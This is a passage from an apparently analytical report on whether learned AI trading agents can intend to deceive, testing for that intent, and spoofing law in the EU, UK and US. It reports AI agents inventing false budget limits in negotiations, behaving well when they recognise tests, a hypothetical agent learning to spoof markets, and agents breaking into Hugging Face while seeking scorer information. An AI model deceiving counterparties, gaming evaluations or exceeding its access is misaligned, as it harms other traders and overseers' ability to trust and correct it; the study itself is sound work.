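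A probe produces only a score, so it can't identify which order was the decoy or whom the agent meant to mislead. A probe that looks for knowing falsehoods may also have nothing to detect when the agent places a spoof order, because Vorley and Chanu were right that an order contains no outright false statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues deal with a similar problem by adding a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for, and supplying the agent's answer. An investigator could ask a trading agent whether it wanted its large orders to trade, supply the answer "yes", and see whether the probe scores that answer as a lie.

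At present, a positive result would justify a closer look at the agent but not a finding that it deceived anyone. Cooney and colleagues similarly conclude that detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

A suspicious trace and a probe alarm are usually not independent evidence of deception. A model processes its own trace as it writes, so words about deception in the trace can affect the activations that the probe measures. When Hollinsworth and colleagues left the traces in place for two families of models, every probe's score on one of their tests improved, which suggests that the probes were using the traces. Researchers also often use traces to decide which examples count as lies, and a probe tested on those examples will tend to agree with the traces. Finally, an agent role-playing a crooked trader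 may both write like one and trigger the probe.

Investigators could make the trace and the probe more independent by removing the trace before applying the probe, and by using a probe whose training labels did not come from traces. As with any two spoofing detectors, they would also need to measure how often both give a false alarm on the same honest run, including role-play runs.

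## Whether a learned policy can have intent, and how to test for it

Trading records, reasoning traces and probes can be evidence of intent only if a learned policy can have intent. People who disagree about whether it can often mean different things by "intent", and investigators can test for intent in only some of those senses.

### What people mean by intent

In everyday speech, intent is a conscious state of mind. The best reason to apply this standard to learned policies is that it explains why intent matters to blame. People resent a deliberate lie more than a mistake because the liar knew what they were doing. If a policy isn't aware of anything, it hasn't chosen to mislead anyone in that sense, however much its orders look like a spoofer's. *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 law article by Gervais and Nay, describes the philosopher John Searle's related argument that a computer's states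 have only the meaning its designers give them.

An investigator who had to prove that an agent was conscious could not begin, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Juries in the spoofing trials did not need this proof, because they could assume the traders were conscious. Requiring consciousness would also be odd, because if a conscious agent and an unconscious one placed the same decoy orders for the same reasons and cost other traders the same amount of money, only the conscious agent would have deceived anybody.

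The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a much less demanding approach, the "intentional stance", which explains a system's behaviour by its goals and reasons rather than its internal mechanics. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code. This approach suits learned policies, whose code is often no help. The agent in Byrd's simulation was a set of profit estimates that few people could interpret, but an observer could predict its orders by treating it as a trader who wanted to push up the price before selling.

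The weakness of Dennett's stance is that a description can be convenient without being right. Mizuta's fixed list of instructions looked like a plan, but it would have made the same trades if the other buyers had stopped following the price. A defender of Dennett could fairly reply that such a fragile pattern was never good evidence of a goal. But then the evidence depends on what a system does when circumstances change, which a single trading record doesn't show.

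Intent can also be defined causally, so that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome helps explain why it chose one action over another. This definition does not require consciousness, and it fits the definition of deception, in which the deceiver acts *because* the false belief is useful. We can test for this kind of intent by changing the outcome and seeing whether the choice changes. The definition may seem too broad, since a thermostat also stops heating once the room is warm, but we can narrow it by requiring the system to adapt to many different changes. A more serious objection is that a learned policy may act out of a habit acquired in training, in which case the outcome explains why the policy exists but may not influence what it does now.

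### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay think that lawyers can avoid much of this argument. In their view, courts use intent to decide who is bound, who is to blame and who bears a risk, and it has never been simply a report of somebody's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed that he was joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay ask when a court should *treat* an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

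They propose five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting is. They would attribute the conduct to the people or companies behind the system. They oppose convicting the machine itself of a crime, because punishment presupposes something that can be blamed and sanctioned in a morally meaningful way.

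They also report two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while the researchers introduced missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

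The persistence result supports the claim that the agent was trying to build the server, as it had been told to do, but it is of little use in a spoofing case. In such a case, the dispute is about which effect of the order the trader wanted, and an agent that pursues profit stubbornly might want its large bid either to fill or to mislead people. The invented budget limits are more relevant because a false limit has an obvious use in bargaining. A stronger experiment would have included negotiations in which the lie could not help. Gervais and Nay also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering. They offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for somebody else to check the scoring.

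Their factor about unexplained behaviour works better as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. If a company profits from a system that nobody can explain, it may be fair to put that burden on the company. But a trading order that nobody can explain could easily be a mistake, so the lack of an explanation isn't evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

### Direct intent, oblique intent and recklessness

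Lawyers distinguish several degrees of guilty mind, and a test for machines has to test for the right one. Hal Ashton of University College London has tried to translate the common-law categories into terms that apply to algorithms.

Direct intent means acting in order to bring about a result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) lists the requirements that Ashton drew from the law. The agent must believe that its action could cause the result, but the result doesn't have to be likely and the attempt doesn't have to succeed. An agent that intends a result also intends the steps necessary to reach it. If an agent means to sell at an inflated price, and believes it can do so only by misleading other traders, it directly intends to mislead them.

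Oblique intent covers side effects. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) gives the example of a man who blows up his own plane in flight to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. English juries may infer intent to kill in such a case.

Ashton's formal version sets a threshold of confidence, such as 95%. An agent that directly intends one result obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability exceeds the threshold in either of two situations:

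- the agent takes the action
- the agent takes the action and gets the result it wanted

The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But they are certain to die if the plan works, so the man obliquely intends their deaths.

Recklessness is a lower standard than intent. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, it means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

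| State of mind | A trading agent that places a large bid |
|---|---|
| Direct intent | It places the bid so that other traders will wrongly think demand has risen |
| Oblique intent | It places the bid to test the speed of its connection, knowing that other traders are virtually certain to be misled |
| Recklessness | It knows there is a substantial risk of misleading them and goes ahead without a good reason |

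Oblique intent would be too broad a standard for spoofing by AI agents. Ashton points out that it has a practical advantage, because an investigator doesn't have to work out how much the agent values each possible result. But if Coscia was right that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, each of them knows when placing an order that they will almost certainly cancel it. With a threshold of 95%, they would all obliquely intend to cancel, and the spoofing ban would cover ordinary market making. The Seventh Circuit avoids this by treating a trader who is willing to trade under some condition as lacking the forbidden intent. That standard is much closer to direct intent, so a useful test for spoofing has to identify what the agent was aiming at.

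### A definition based on the agent's reasons

Ward and colleagues offer a test for intent. In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

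The full definition compares policies instead of single actions. It uses the agent's utility, a number for how good each result is for the agent, and its expected utility, which is the average weighted by probability. Call the agent's actual policy π and an alternative it could have followed π′. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in particular circumstances if there is a set of outcomes Y and a set of circumstances W that meet three conditions:

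1. Y includes the outcome, and W includes the circumstances.
2. The expected utility of π is no higher than the expected utility of π′ when, in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y are fixed as they would have been under π.
3. Y and W contain nothing unnecessary. If anything is removed from either, condition 2 fails.

The third condition excludes side effects such as Alice's car. In the full version, each outcome in Y can have its own set of circumstances, because an agent may want different things at different times.

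### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a small sell order that earns $50 if it fills. The order has a 0.3 chance of filling on its own, and a 0.8 chance if other traders wrongly believe that demand has risen. The agent can create that belief by placing a large decoy bid, which costs the agent $10 on average because someone occasionally trades against the bid.

- With the decoy: 0.8 × $50 − $10 = $30
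- Without the decoy: 0.3 × $50 = $15
- Without the decoy, but with the false belief guaranteed: 0.8 × $50 = $40

The agent does better by placing the decoy. But if the other traders were going to hold the false belief anyway, the agent would do better without the decoy, making $40 instead of $30. The agent therefore places the decoy to cause the false belief.

Condition 3 still needs checking, because $40 is more than enough to satisfy condition 2. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of day. On three of them the small order fills regardless, on two it never fills, and on the other five it fills only if the traders hold the false belief. Without the decoy, guaranteeing the belief on one of those five kinds of day adds $5 to the agent's average. Guaranteeing it on three raises the average from $15 to $30, which just matches the decoy policy, while guaranteeing it on two raises the average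 only to $25. Any three of the five therefore form a smallest sufficient set. Each of the five belongs to at least one such set, so the agent intentionally causes the false belief on all five. On the remaining kinds of day, the belief makes no difference to the agent, so the definition doesn't count it as intended.

Now suppose a trader has no small order and places a large bid that has a 0.2 chance of filling and earns $100 if it does, so bidding is worth $20 on average. Other traders may react to the bid, but this trader would gain nothing if their reaction were guaranteed, so the trader didn't bid in order to cause it.

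A trader who gains from both the small sell order and the large bid is harder to judge. Their sell order is the same as the agent's, and their bid misleads people in the same way, but they also want the bid to fill and earn $20 from it on average. Others could still hold a false belief about the bid, for example by taking it for lasting demand when the trader plans to resell at once. The table shows what each trader expects to earn with and without the large bid.

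| Trader | Normal market | False belief guaranteed | Nobody misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the bid only as a decoy | $30 with, $15 without | $30 with, $40 without | $5 with, $15 without |
| Wants only the large bid to fill | $20 with, $0 without | $20 with, $0 without | $20 with, $0 without |
| Gains both ways | $60 with, $15 without | $60 with, $40 without | $35 with, $15 without |

For the trader who gains both ways, not bidding is worth $40 if only the false belief is guaranteed, $35 if only the profit from the large bid is guaranteed, and $60 if both are. Under the definition, the trader therefore intends both outcomes, much as someone may give to charity both to help people and to impress their friends. A US court might well acquit this trader of spoofing because they were willing to let the large bid trade. The market maker in Cartea and colleagues' Amazon example was in a similar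 position.

The court's answer seems better here. This trader would place the same bid even if it misled nobody, since $35 is more than $15. Under the definition, the false belief is part of the trader's reason because they profit from it, even though it didn't change what they did. That is a weak basis for accusing someone of deception, though it may be a sensible way to describe mixed motives.

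The choice of alternative also affects the result. So far the alternative has been not to bid, which tests whether the agent wanted to mislead people. The US ban depends on the intent to *cancel*, and a better test of that is to compare cancelling the decoy with placing the same decoy and leaving it open. Suppose leaving it open would cost $60 on average, giving the agent a net loss of $20. If the open bid were guaranteed to trade no more often than the cancelled one, leaving it open would be worth $30, the same as cancelling. The agent therefore cancels to keep the bid from trading.

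### How this differs from the earlier definition

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Its test for intent also fixes an outcome and checks whether another action becomes at least as good, but in two stages. The first identifies what the agent wanted to *affect*. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation wants to affect whether the patient lives. The second identifies which result the agent wanted, by picking the best one that the agent considered possible. The surgeon therefore intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

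Counting only the best possible result as intended causes problems. If a decoy might raise the price by one tick or by three, the agent would intend only the three-tick rise, even though one tick might have been enough to make the decoy worthwhile. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw a related difficulty with actions whose results are uncertain. It sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize. They suggest that "hopes" may be a better word, perhaps covering every reasonably good result.

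Ward and colleagues add that, under the older definition, an agent can count as intending things it can't influence. Suppose that on some days a mistaken news report convinces everyone that demand has risen, whether or not the agent places its decoy. The older definition counts the agent as intending the false belief on those days too, while the newer one doesn't, because the decoy changed nothing. The newer definition is more precise about what the agent caused, but the older one may suit spoofing law better, since a spoof is complete when the trader places the order, even if nobody falls for it.

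Both definitions depend on which alternatives the investigator considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Investigators should name the alternative they used, because a different choice can lead to a different finding of intent on the same facts.

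Ashton's main complaint about the older definition also applies to the newer one. The investigator must know what the agent values and assume that the agent always chooses what is best for it. The calculation may even require values for situations that make no sense, such as an insurer paying for an explosion that never happened.

### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a second definition that relies only on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree when an agent finds the best policy in every altered situation and departs from its usual policy only for a strictly higher reward. Real systems do not meet these conditions, so their test results can support a finding of intent but cannot prove it.

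They first applied the behavioural definition to published results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers later put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of them, so by this test they did intend to get it.

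Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing the prompt. They told the model to make a user say "banana", and it began dropping hints about a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, the hints stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept trying. The apple version is a useful control because it shows that the model didn't stop at the mention of just any fruit.

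Another test shows how the definition can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped translating once the user was guaranteed to have that knowledge. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

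These are demonstrations more than measurements, because Ward and colleagues show individual exchanges without reporting how often GPT-4 gave each answer. GPT-4 is now very old, but the method applies equally well to newer models.

### Testing an agent suspected of spoofing

The same approach suggests an experiment on a trading agent, provided that investigators can copy it.

1. Copy the agent with the same instructions and memory, and place it in a replay of the market just before it placed the large bid.
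2. Run the unchanged replay many times to see how often the agent places the bid and then cancels it.
3. Run a version in which other traders ignore the bid, so misleading them brings no benefit. Give the agent enough information to discover this.
4. Run a control version that changes something irrelevant, such as the name of the commodity.

If the agent placed and cancelled the bid in 80 of 100 unchanged runs, 78 of 100 control runs and only 12 of 100 runs in which the other traders ignored the bid, that would be strong evidence that it placed the bid to influence them. A second version of the test could give the small order its higher chance of filling whatever the agent does. The agent in the worked example should stop placing the bid in both versions, because the decoy would then only cost it money, while the trader who gains both ways would continue.

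Courts can't rerun a person's decision with one condition changed, so jurors had to imagine what Smith would have done without his small order. Anthropic did something similar to this experiment when it edited and reran Claude Mythos 5's transcripts.

Nandi and colleagues compare profits to measure whether a strategy benefits from the market's response. Letting the agent choose again tests whether that benefit influences its choice.

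Even an agent that stops may have learned only that large bids raise prices. Under Ward and colleagues' main definition, intent depends on how the agent itself represents the world, so an agent that doesn't represent other traders' beliefs can't intend to change them, though it can still intend to raise the price.

An investigator could test this in a language model by telling it that the other traders have recognised the bid as a decoy, before prices reflect this. An agent that understands how the trick works should stop immediately, because it would expect the trick to fail. One that has learned only a link between bids and prices would probably carry on until it lost money. Stopping could also mean that the agent was avoiding getting caught, so in a separate run the investigator should tell it that the exchange has noticed the bid but the other traders still believe it.

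### Where the test can fail

The investigator needs the exact agent, including its instructions, its memory and any tools it used. A company may refuse to hand these over, or may have deactivated the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A newer version is a poor substitute, since training may have changed the behaviour under investigation.

The replay also has to be realistic. Exchange records show what happened after the agent placed its bid, but not what would have happened if it hadn't, so the investigator has to simulate the other traders. Nandi and colleagues found that different simulations can give different estimates of how far a large order moves the price. If the simulated traders hardly react to the decoy even in the unchanged replay, the agent may stop placing it there too, and the investigator will learn nothing from the comparison.

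Agents that recognise tests create a similar problem, because they may behave well in every version. The unchanged replay offers some protection, since the investigator knows the experiment has failed if the original conduct doesn't reappear there. But it doesn't help when only the edited version looks artificial. If nobody in the edited market reacts to an enormous bid, the agent might stop because it has noticed the experiment, rather than because misleading people no longer benefits it. A control that looks equally artificial, but in which misleading people still benefits the agent, would help to separate these explanations.

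Habits are the hardest problem in judging whether a learned policy has intent. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was there, and it kept running there after the coin had moved. A trading agent might go on placing decoys in a market where they no longer work, because nothing it observes shows that the market has changed. By the behavioural definition it wouldn't intend to mislead anyone, yet it would have acquired the habit because misleading people was profitable. Conduct that stops when the benefit disappears is good evidence of intent in the causal sense, but if it continues, the agent may be sincere or just slow to adapt.

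Retraining can help tell these apart. The investigator trains new copies from scratch in a market where decoys bring no benefit. If the copies never learn to place decoys, the original agent probably learned to do so because misleading people was profitable. That finding would help a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, but it wouldn't settle a case under the US ban, which concerns intent when placing the order.

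## Rules that do not require proof of the agent's intent

A company's AI agent could spoof for weeks without anyone breaking the US ban. The ban requires an intent to cancel, so a prosecutor needs a defendant who had that intent. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can charge the agent. Prosecutors can charge the company, but courts normally look for a company's intent in the people who work for it, and perhaps none of them intended to cancel the orders.

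Suppose a small firm trains an agent in a simulated market and rewards it for profit. The agent's instructions forbid manipulation, and staff test it for large losses but not for its effect on other traders. Once it trades real money, the agent places large bids, sells at the higher price that follows, and cancels the bids. In three weeks it earns the firm £40,000 and costs other traders £400,000, and nobody at the firm notices.

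A counterfactual test might show that the agent placed the bids to mislead other traders, but US law has no settled rule for treating an AI agent's aim as its owner's intent. The owner's intent is easier to prove once somebody has warned the firm, because managers who then leave the agent running know where the profit comes from. Even then, a conviction is far from certain. Thakkar's prosecution failed partly because it depended on what he knew about another person's plans.

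### Judging orders by their effect

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), defines market manipulation to include placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The definition does not mention the trader's intent. The article also covers algorithmic orders and cancellations that have this effect, for example by making genuine orders harder for others to identify. Britain kept a version of this rule after leaving the EU.

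Traders have a defence if they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted. They must prove both.

An annex lists indicators that investigators must consider, though they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. One is the extent to which a trader's orders change the visible order book and are then removed before they are executed. A recital in the more detailed EU rules, reproduced by Gibraltar Laws, adds that some of the practices listed in those rules may be legitimate if the trader can establish the defence.

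France's highest administrative court applied a similar rule for energy markets in 2021, in a case about the trading company Vitol. According to *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT*, the court held that an order only had to be likely to send a misleading signal. The regulator did not have to prove that the order had sent one or that Vitol had intended to manipulate the market.

EU criminal law is stricter about intent. A separate 2014 directive requires member states to make serious market manipulation a crime when someone commits it intentionally. Britain's criminal offence also requires intent to create a misleading impression.

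The small firm would probably escape the criminal offence but not the civil rule. Its agent's bids made demand look much stronger than it was. The firm would also struggle to prove it had legitimate reasons for bids nobody there knew about.

### What the British cases proved

Two British spoofing cases show how much a regulator has to prove under a rule like this. Judges decided both under section 118 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an earlier law with similar wording. In a 2010 case involving Winterflood Securities, the Court of Appeal had already ruled that two kinds of market abuse did not require an "actuating purpose", meaning a purpose that motivates someone to act (Corporate Law and Governance's *FSA wins market abuse case in Court of Appeal* (2010)).

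The Upper Tribunal's *7722656 Canada Inc formerly Swift Trade and Peter Beck* (2013) concerned Swift Trade, a Canadian company whose dealers around the world placed some 16 million orders on the London Stock Exchange in about a year. They used contracts for differences, which are bets on a share's price. Whenever a dealer ordered one, the broker's computer automatically placed a matching share order that other traders could see. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, accused Swift Trade of layering and fined it £8 million.

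Much of the trading evidence resembled that in the US cases, but the evidence about dealers' loss limits had no counterpart there. Swift Trade typically allowed a dealer to lose no more than £100 or £150 a day. Orders for 20,000 shares were common, and if one traded and the price then moved a penny the wrong way, the dealer would lose £200. A dealer with that limit could hardly have wanted the order to trade. Investigators could make the same calculation for an AI agent that learned to trade under a strict loss limit.

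Emails supported the accusation. When Swift Trade considered software that would restrict how quickly dealers could cancel orders, one manager objected that without cancelling the big orders, "our strategy is a losing one". The tribunal concluded that the trading was deliberate and "designed to deceive other market users", which was more than section 118 required. Swift Trade appealed on other grounds, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the regulator, according to the FCA's *Statement regarding Swift Trade Court of Appeal judgment*.

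In the High Court case *The Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd* (2015), three traders based in Hungary had been layering with money from Da Vinci Invest, an investment manager, in return for half of the profits. Mr Justice Snowden held that market abuse under section 118 did not require any particular state of mind. Whether the orders were "likely to give a false or misleading impression" depended on how other people would probably see them.

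He also held Da Vinci responsible for what the traders did on its behalf, whatever its directors knew. Otherwise, he reasoned, managers would benefit from paying as little attention as possible to their traders or automated systems. Because this reasoning covers automated systems, it suggests that a British court would hold the small firm responsible for its agent. But the Da Vinci case concerned people who used an algorithm to generate trading signals, so it did not test whether a firm is responsible for what a learned policy does.

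In the US cases, it was often unclear how investigators had chosen their examples, a weakness the FCA's evidence dealt with well. An investigator found 1,862 bursts of trading with at least 75 orders each. He took a random sample of 25 and added two he had chosen himself. Statistical experts on both sides accepted the method. In the sample, the traders cancelled about eight shares in large orders for every one that traded, but in small orders they cancelled about one for every three that traded.

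Oliver Linton, the FCA's statistical expert, was 95% confident that more than 90% of the bursts were of the same nature. A rough calculation supports this. If a tenth of the bursts had followed some other pattern, a random sample of 25 would have had only about a 7% chance of including none of them.

### The problem of a "false" signal

Although Snowden did not require proof of intent, he still relied heavily on the traders' purpose. A large bid is a real offer to buy while it stays in the order book. A court needs something to compare the bid's impression with before it can call that impression false, and Snowden compared it with what the traders wanted. He inferred from their cancellations and other conduct that their purpose "was not in truth to sell or buy" as their orders indicated.

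Similarly, the regulator's guidance described the practice as withdrawing orders "in order to give a misleading impression", although the statute did not mention purpose.

So neither British case shows how a judge would treat orders that misled other traders without evidence of a purpose behind them. For a learned policy, a court could compare what an order leads other traders to expect with what the agent usually does. Suppose 20% of other traders' large bids at similar prices are at least partly filled, but only 0.5% of the agent's are. Anyone who reads the agent's bids as ordinary demand will badly overestimate how much it will buy. A court could find this without deciding whether the agent has any aims.

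An effects-based rule might also catch honest traders, such as market makers whose software cancels orders whenever prices move. It might also catch a trader who bids on three exchanges but wants only one bid to fill. The Seventh Circuit's reasoning in *Smith* seems to protect that trader, who under an effects-based rule would have to either argue that nobody was likely to be misled or prove the defence.

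The risk is easier to accept when the consequence is a warning or a limit on cancellations than when it is prison, so the EU's division between civil and criminal rules seems sensible.

### Duties to supervise and test

A firm can also be at fault for how it managed an agent, even if nobody there wanted the agent to spoof. At Da Vinci, for example, managing director Hendrick Klein gave three strangers access to the firm's money without checking their backgrounds. A check might have revealed that Swift Trade had suspended all three in 2007 after complaints about suspected layering. Da Vinci monitored whether they made money and stayed within their trading limits, but not how they traded.

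A firm faced no penalty if it had reasonable grounds to believe its conduct was lawful, or had taken all reasonable precautions. Snowden held that a firm could not rely on the first defence if it had never considered whether its traders were manipulating the market.

The FCA also alleged that Klein had suspected the truth and ignored it. Snowden rejected this. After Goldman Sachs, the broker, cut off the traders, one of them sent an explanation with comments that could easily have referred to layering. Klein promptly forwarded it to Goldman Sachs and offered the trading logs, which a guilty man would probably not have done. Snowden still called the firm's approach "irresponsible and reckless". The evidence proved recklessness but not knowledge. The FCA announced that the court had imposed penalties totalling £7,570,000 on Da Vinci, the traders and the traders' own company.

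The small firm made a similar mistake. It tested its agent for losses, which would hurt the firm, but not for manipulation, which would hurt others. Its written ban would be poor evidence of reasonable precautions if nobody checked whether the agent complied.

US law has some comparable rules outside the spoofing ban. The CFTC's general rule against fraud and manipulation, Rule 180.1, covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. Another rule requires registered firms to supervise their trading diligently. But a small firm that trades only its own money may not have to register, so the duty might not apply to it.

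EU rules go further by requiring investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them. Firms must also be able to cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once and monitor their trading for manipulation. But the spoofing agent could pass a test for crashes, excessive orders or heavy losses. To find its decoys, the firm would have to test it in a simulated market where other traders react to displayed orders.

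### When compliance is only paperwork

Duties of care can reward firms for producing documents. In March 2007, after the London Stock Exchange complained, Swift Trade sent its dealers an alert saying the exchange banned orders cancelled before anyone could trade. William Morgan, one of its managers, privately called it a "cover-our-ass-alert". The tribunal agreed that such alerts were "no more than cosmetic".

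Pressure from outside the company seems to have had more effect. The exchange later searched its records with a tool that detected apparent layering. Swift Trade accounted for most of the cases the tool found at its two brokers.

| Period | Broker | Apparent layering through that broker |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2007 | Merrill Lynch | 25,917 cases |
| June to August 2007 | Merrill Lynch, after it suspended access and insisted on controls | 128 cases |
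| October 2007 to January 2008 | Penson | 31,834 cases |

Swift Trade moved to Penson in September 2007 without mentioning the earlier complaints. The table suggests that Merrill Lynch's controls worked until Swift Trade found a broker that had not imposed them. But some of the fall may reflect better concealment. In July, Morgan suggested that a dealer show 60,000 shares instead of 150,000, which he thought would "probably be ok".

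A regulator could make empty paperwork less useful to firms by asking for test results and records of how staff responded to alarms. A firm that can show it found decoy orders in a simulation and retrained the agent has better evidence of care than one that has only a policy document. Test results are still imperfect evidence, because an agent could learn to pass a test while spoofing in a way that the test misses.

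### Risky agents without intentions

Duties of this kind could apply to AI well beyond trading. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use these systems. The law could require them to take reasonable care, hold them liable without proof of fault, or presume that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions.

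Ayres and Balkin use libel as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This requirement keeps people from being frightened out of discussing public issues. A language model can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. They think a false statement from a model is more like a defect in a product.

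The argument is persuasive for libel but weaker for spoofing, because the intent requirement in the US ban also separates decoys from the huge number of orders that honest traders cancel. It still serves that purpose when software places the orders. Although software can't be intimidated, its owners might stop offering to trade if every misleading cancellation could lead to a penalty. A duty of reasonable care reduces this problem because it depends on the firm's precautions rather than the effect of each order.

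Scholars also disagree about whether AI agents have intentions in any useful sense. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and Ward and colleagues offer a way to test for intent in its behaviour. Ayres and Balkin could accept such a test and keep their proposal, because a company can owe other people a duty of care whether or not its agent has intentions.

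The choice between reasonable care and liability without fault affects who pays. Ayres and Balkin suggest that a company should have a defence to copyright infringement if it has done enough to reduce the risk. If trading law had the same defence, a firm that tested its agent properly would not pay when the agent spoofed anyway, and the other traders would bear the loss.

Suppose that £100,000 of testing would have stopped the small firm's agent and prevented £400,000 of losses. The tests would have been worth the money, but if the firm risked losing only its £40,000 profit, it would have had no financial reason to pay for them. Making it liable for the full loss would give it a reason, but only if it could pay, and a small company may no longer exist when the penalty is due. Swift Trade had dissolved itself before the FSA issued its decision, and one of the companies that the FCA sued in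 the Da Vinci case had dissolved before the trial.

### Deception and foreseeability in US law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has a test for deception that does not require intent. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. An AI shopping assistant that invented a deadline for a discount could meet this test whatever its developer intended. The test fits the trading agent less well, because spoofing mostly misleads professional traders and their software, and the CFTC regulates futures markets.

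In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November 2026, California alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Under that theory, a court would not need to decide whether the agents mostly wanted solutions or information about the scorer, two motives that METR found hard to separate.

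Foreseeability would count heavily against the small firm too. Since 2015, researchers have published simulations in which manipulation was worthwhile for profit-seeking programs. A firm that trains an agent on trading profit, in a market where other traders read the order book, can hardly claim that spoofing was unpredictable. Courts should still be careful, because almost any accident can look predictable afterwards. A fair test would be based on what a competent developer knew when the firm released the agent.

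### What the CFTC is asking about trading agents

US regulators are still working out how their existing rules apply to AI agents. The CFTC (2026) chose artificial intelligence and "agentic finance" for the first of its new public forums, on October 28, 2026. One session covered whether and how the agency's rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for other people. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the agenda did not include a proposal for a new rule.

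At the forum, CFTC Chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a household appliance that earns rewards from the cryptocurrency Ether and spends them on groceries. He used it to ask whether developers might have to register, who is responsible for an agent's actions, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current rules are based on the assumption that regulators can identify each participant and its role, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he also asked the industry for feedback.

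Selig's questions matter even if regulators stop asking about intent, because under every alternative they must still hold somebody responsible. In the Da Vinci case, Snowden looked at whose credit the traders had used and who was entitled to the profits. This test works well for a trading firm, but it would make the appliance's owner responsible for manipulation, which seems harsh if the owner only wanted help with shopping. The developer is much better placed to test the agent. A registration requirement could help regulators find the developer, but it would not alone settle who should pay.

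Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade in similar ways. This could cause trouble for an effects-based rule. If a thousand agents each place and cancel a small bid at the same moment, the order book may give a very misleading picture of demand, even though no single bid would. A regulator might have to deal with the shared model, since punishing the agents' owners would not change it.

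### When the agent's intent still matters

Rules that ignore intent have a serious disadvantage for anyone trying to prevent the conduct from recurring. Suppose a software fault makes one trading agent duplicate its bids and then cancel the copies, while a second agent has learned that large bids attract buyers. Both might mislead the same number of people and face the same penalty. Correcting the fault should solve the first problem, but the second agent may look for another way to mislead people if a new control stops it from cancelling large orders.

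This kind of restriction protects the firm that imposes it, but traders who are cut off still know the strategy and can use it elsewhere, as the Da Vinci case shows. After Swift Trade suspended the traders in 2007, they found other firms to trade with and eventually reached Da Vinci. When Goldman Sachs cut off their access in December 2010, Da Vinci arranged for a related company to use another broker, and two of the traders were active again by February. They made gross profits of about £1.2 million there before the FSA obtained court orders against them in July.

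Whether the agent's intent matters therefore depends on what someone needs to decide.

| Decision | Does the agent's intent matter? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
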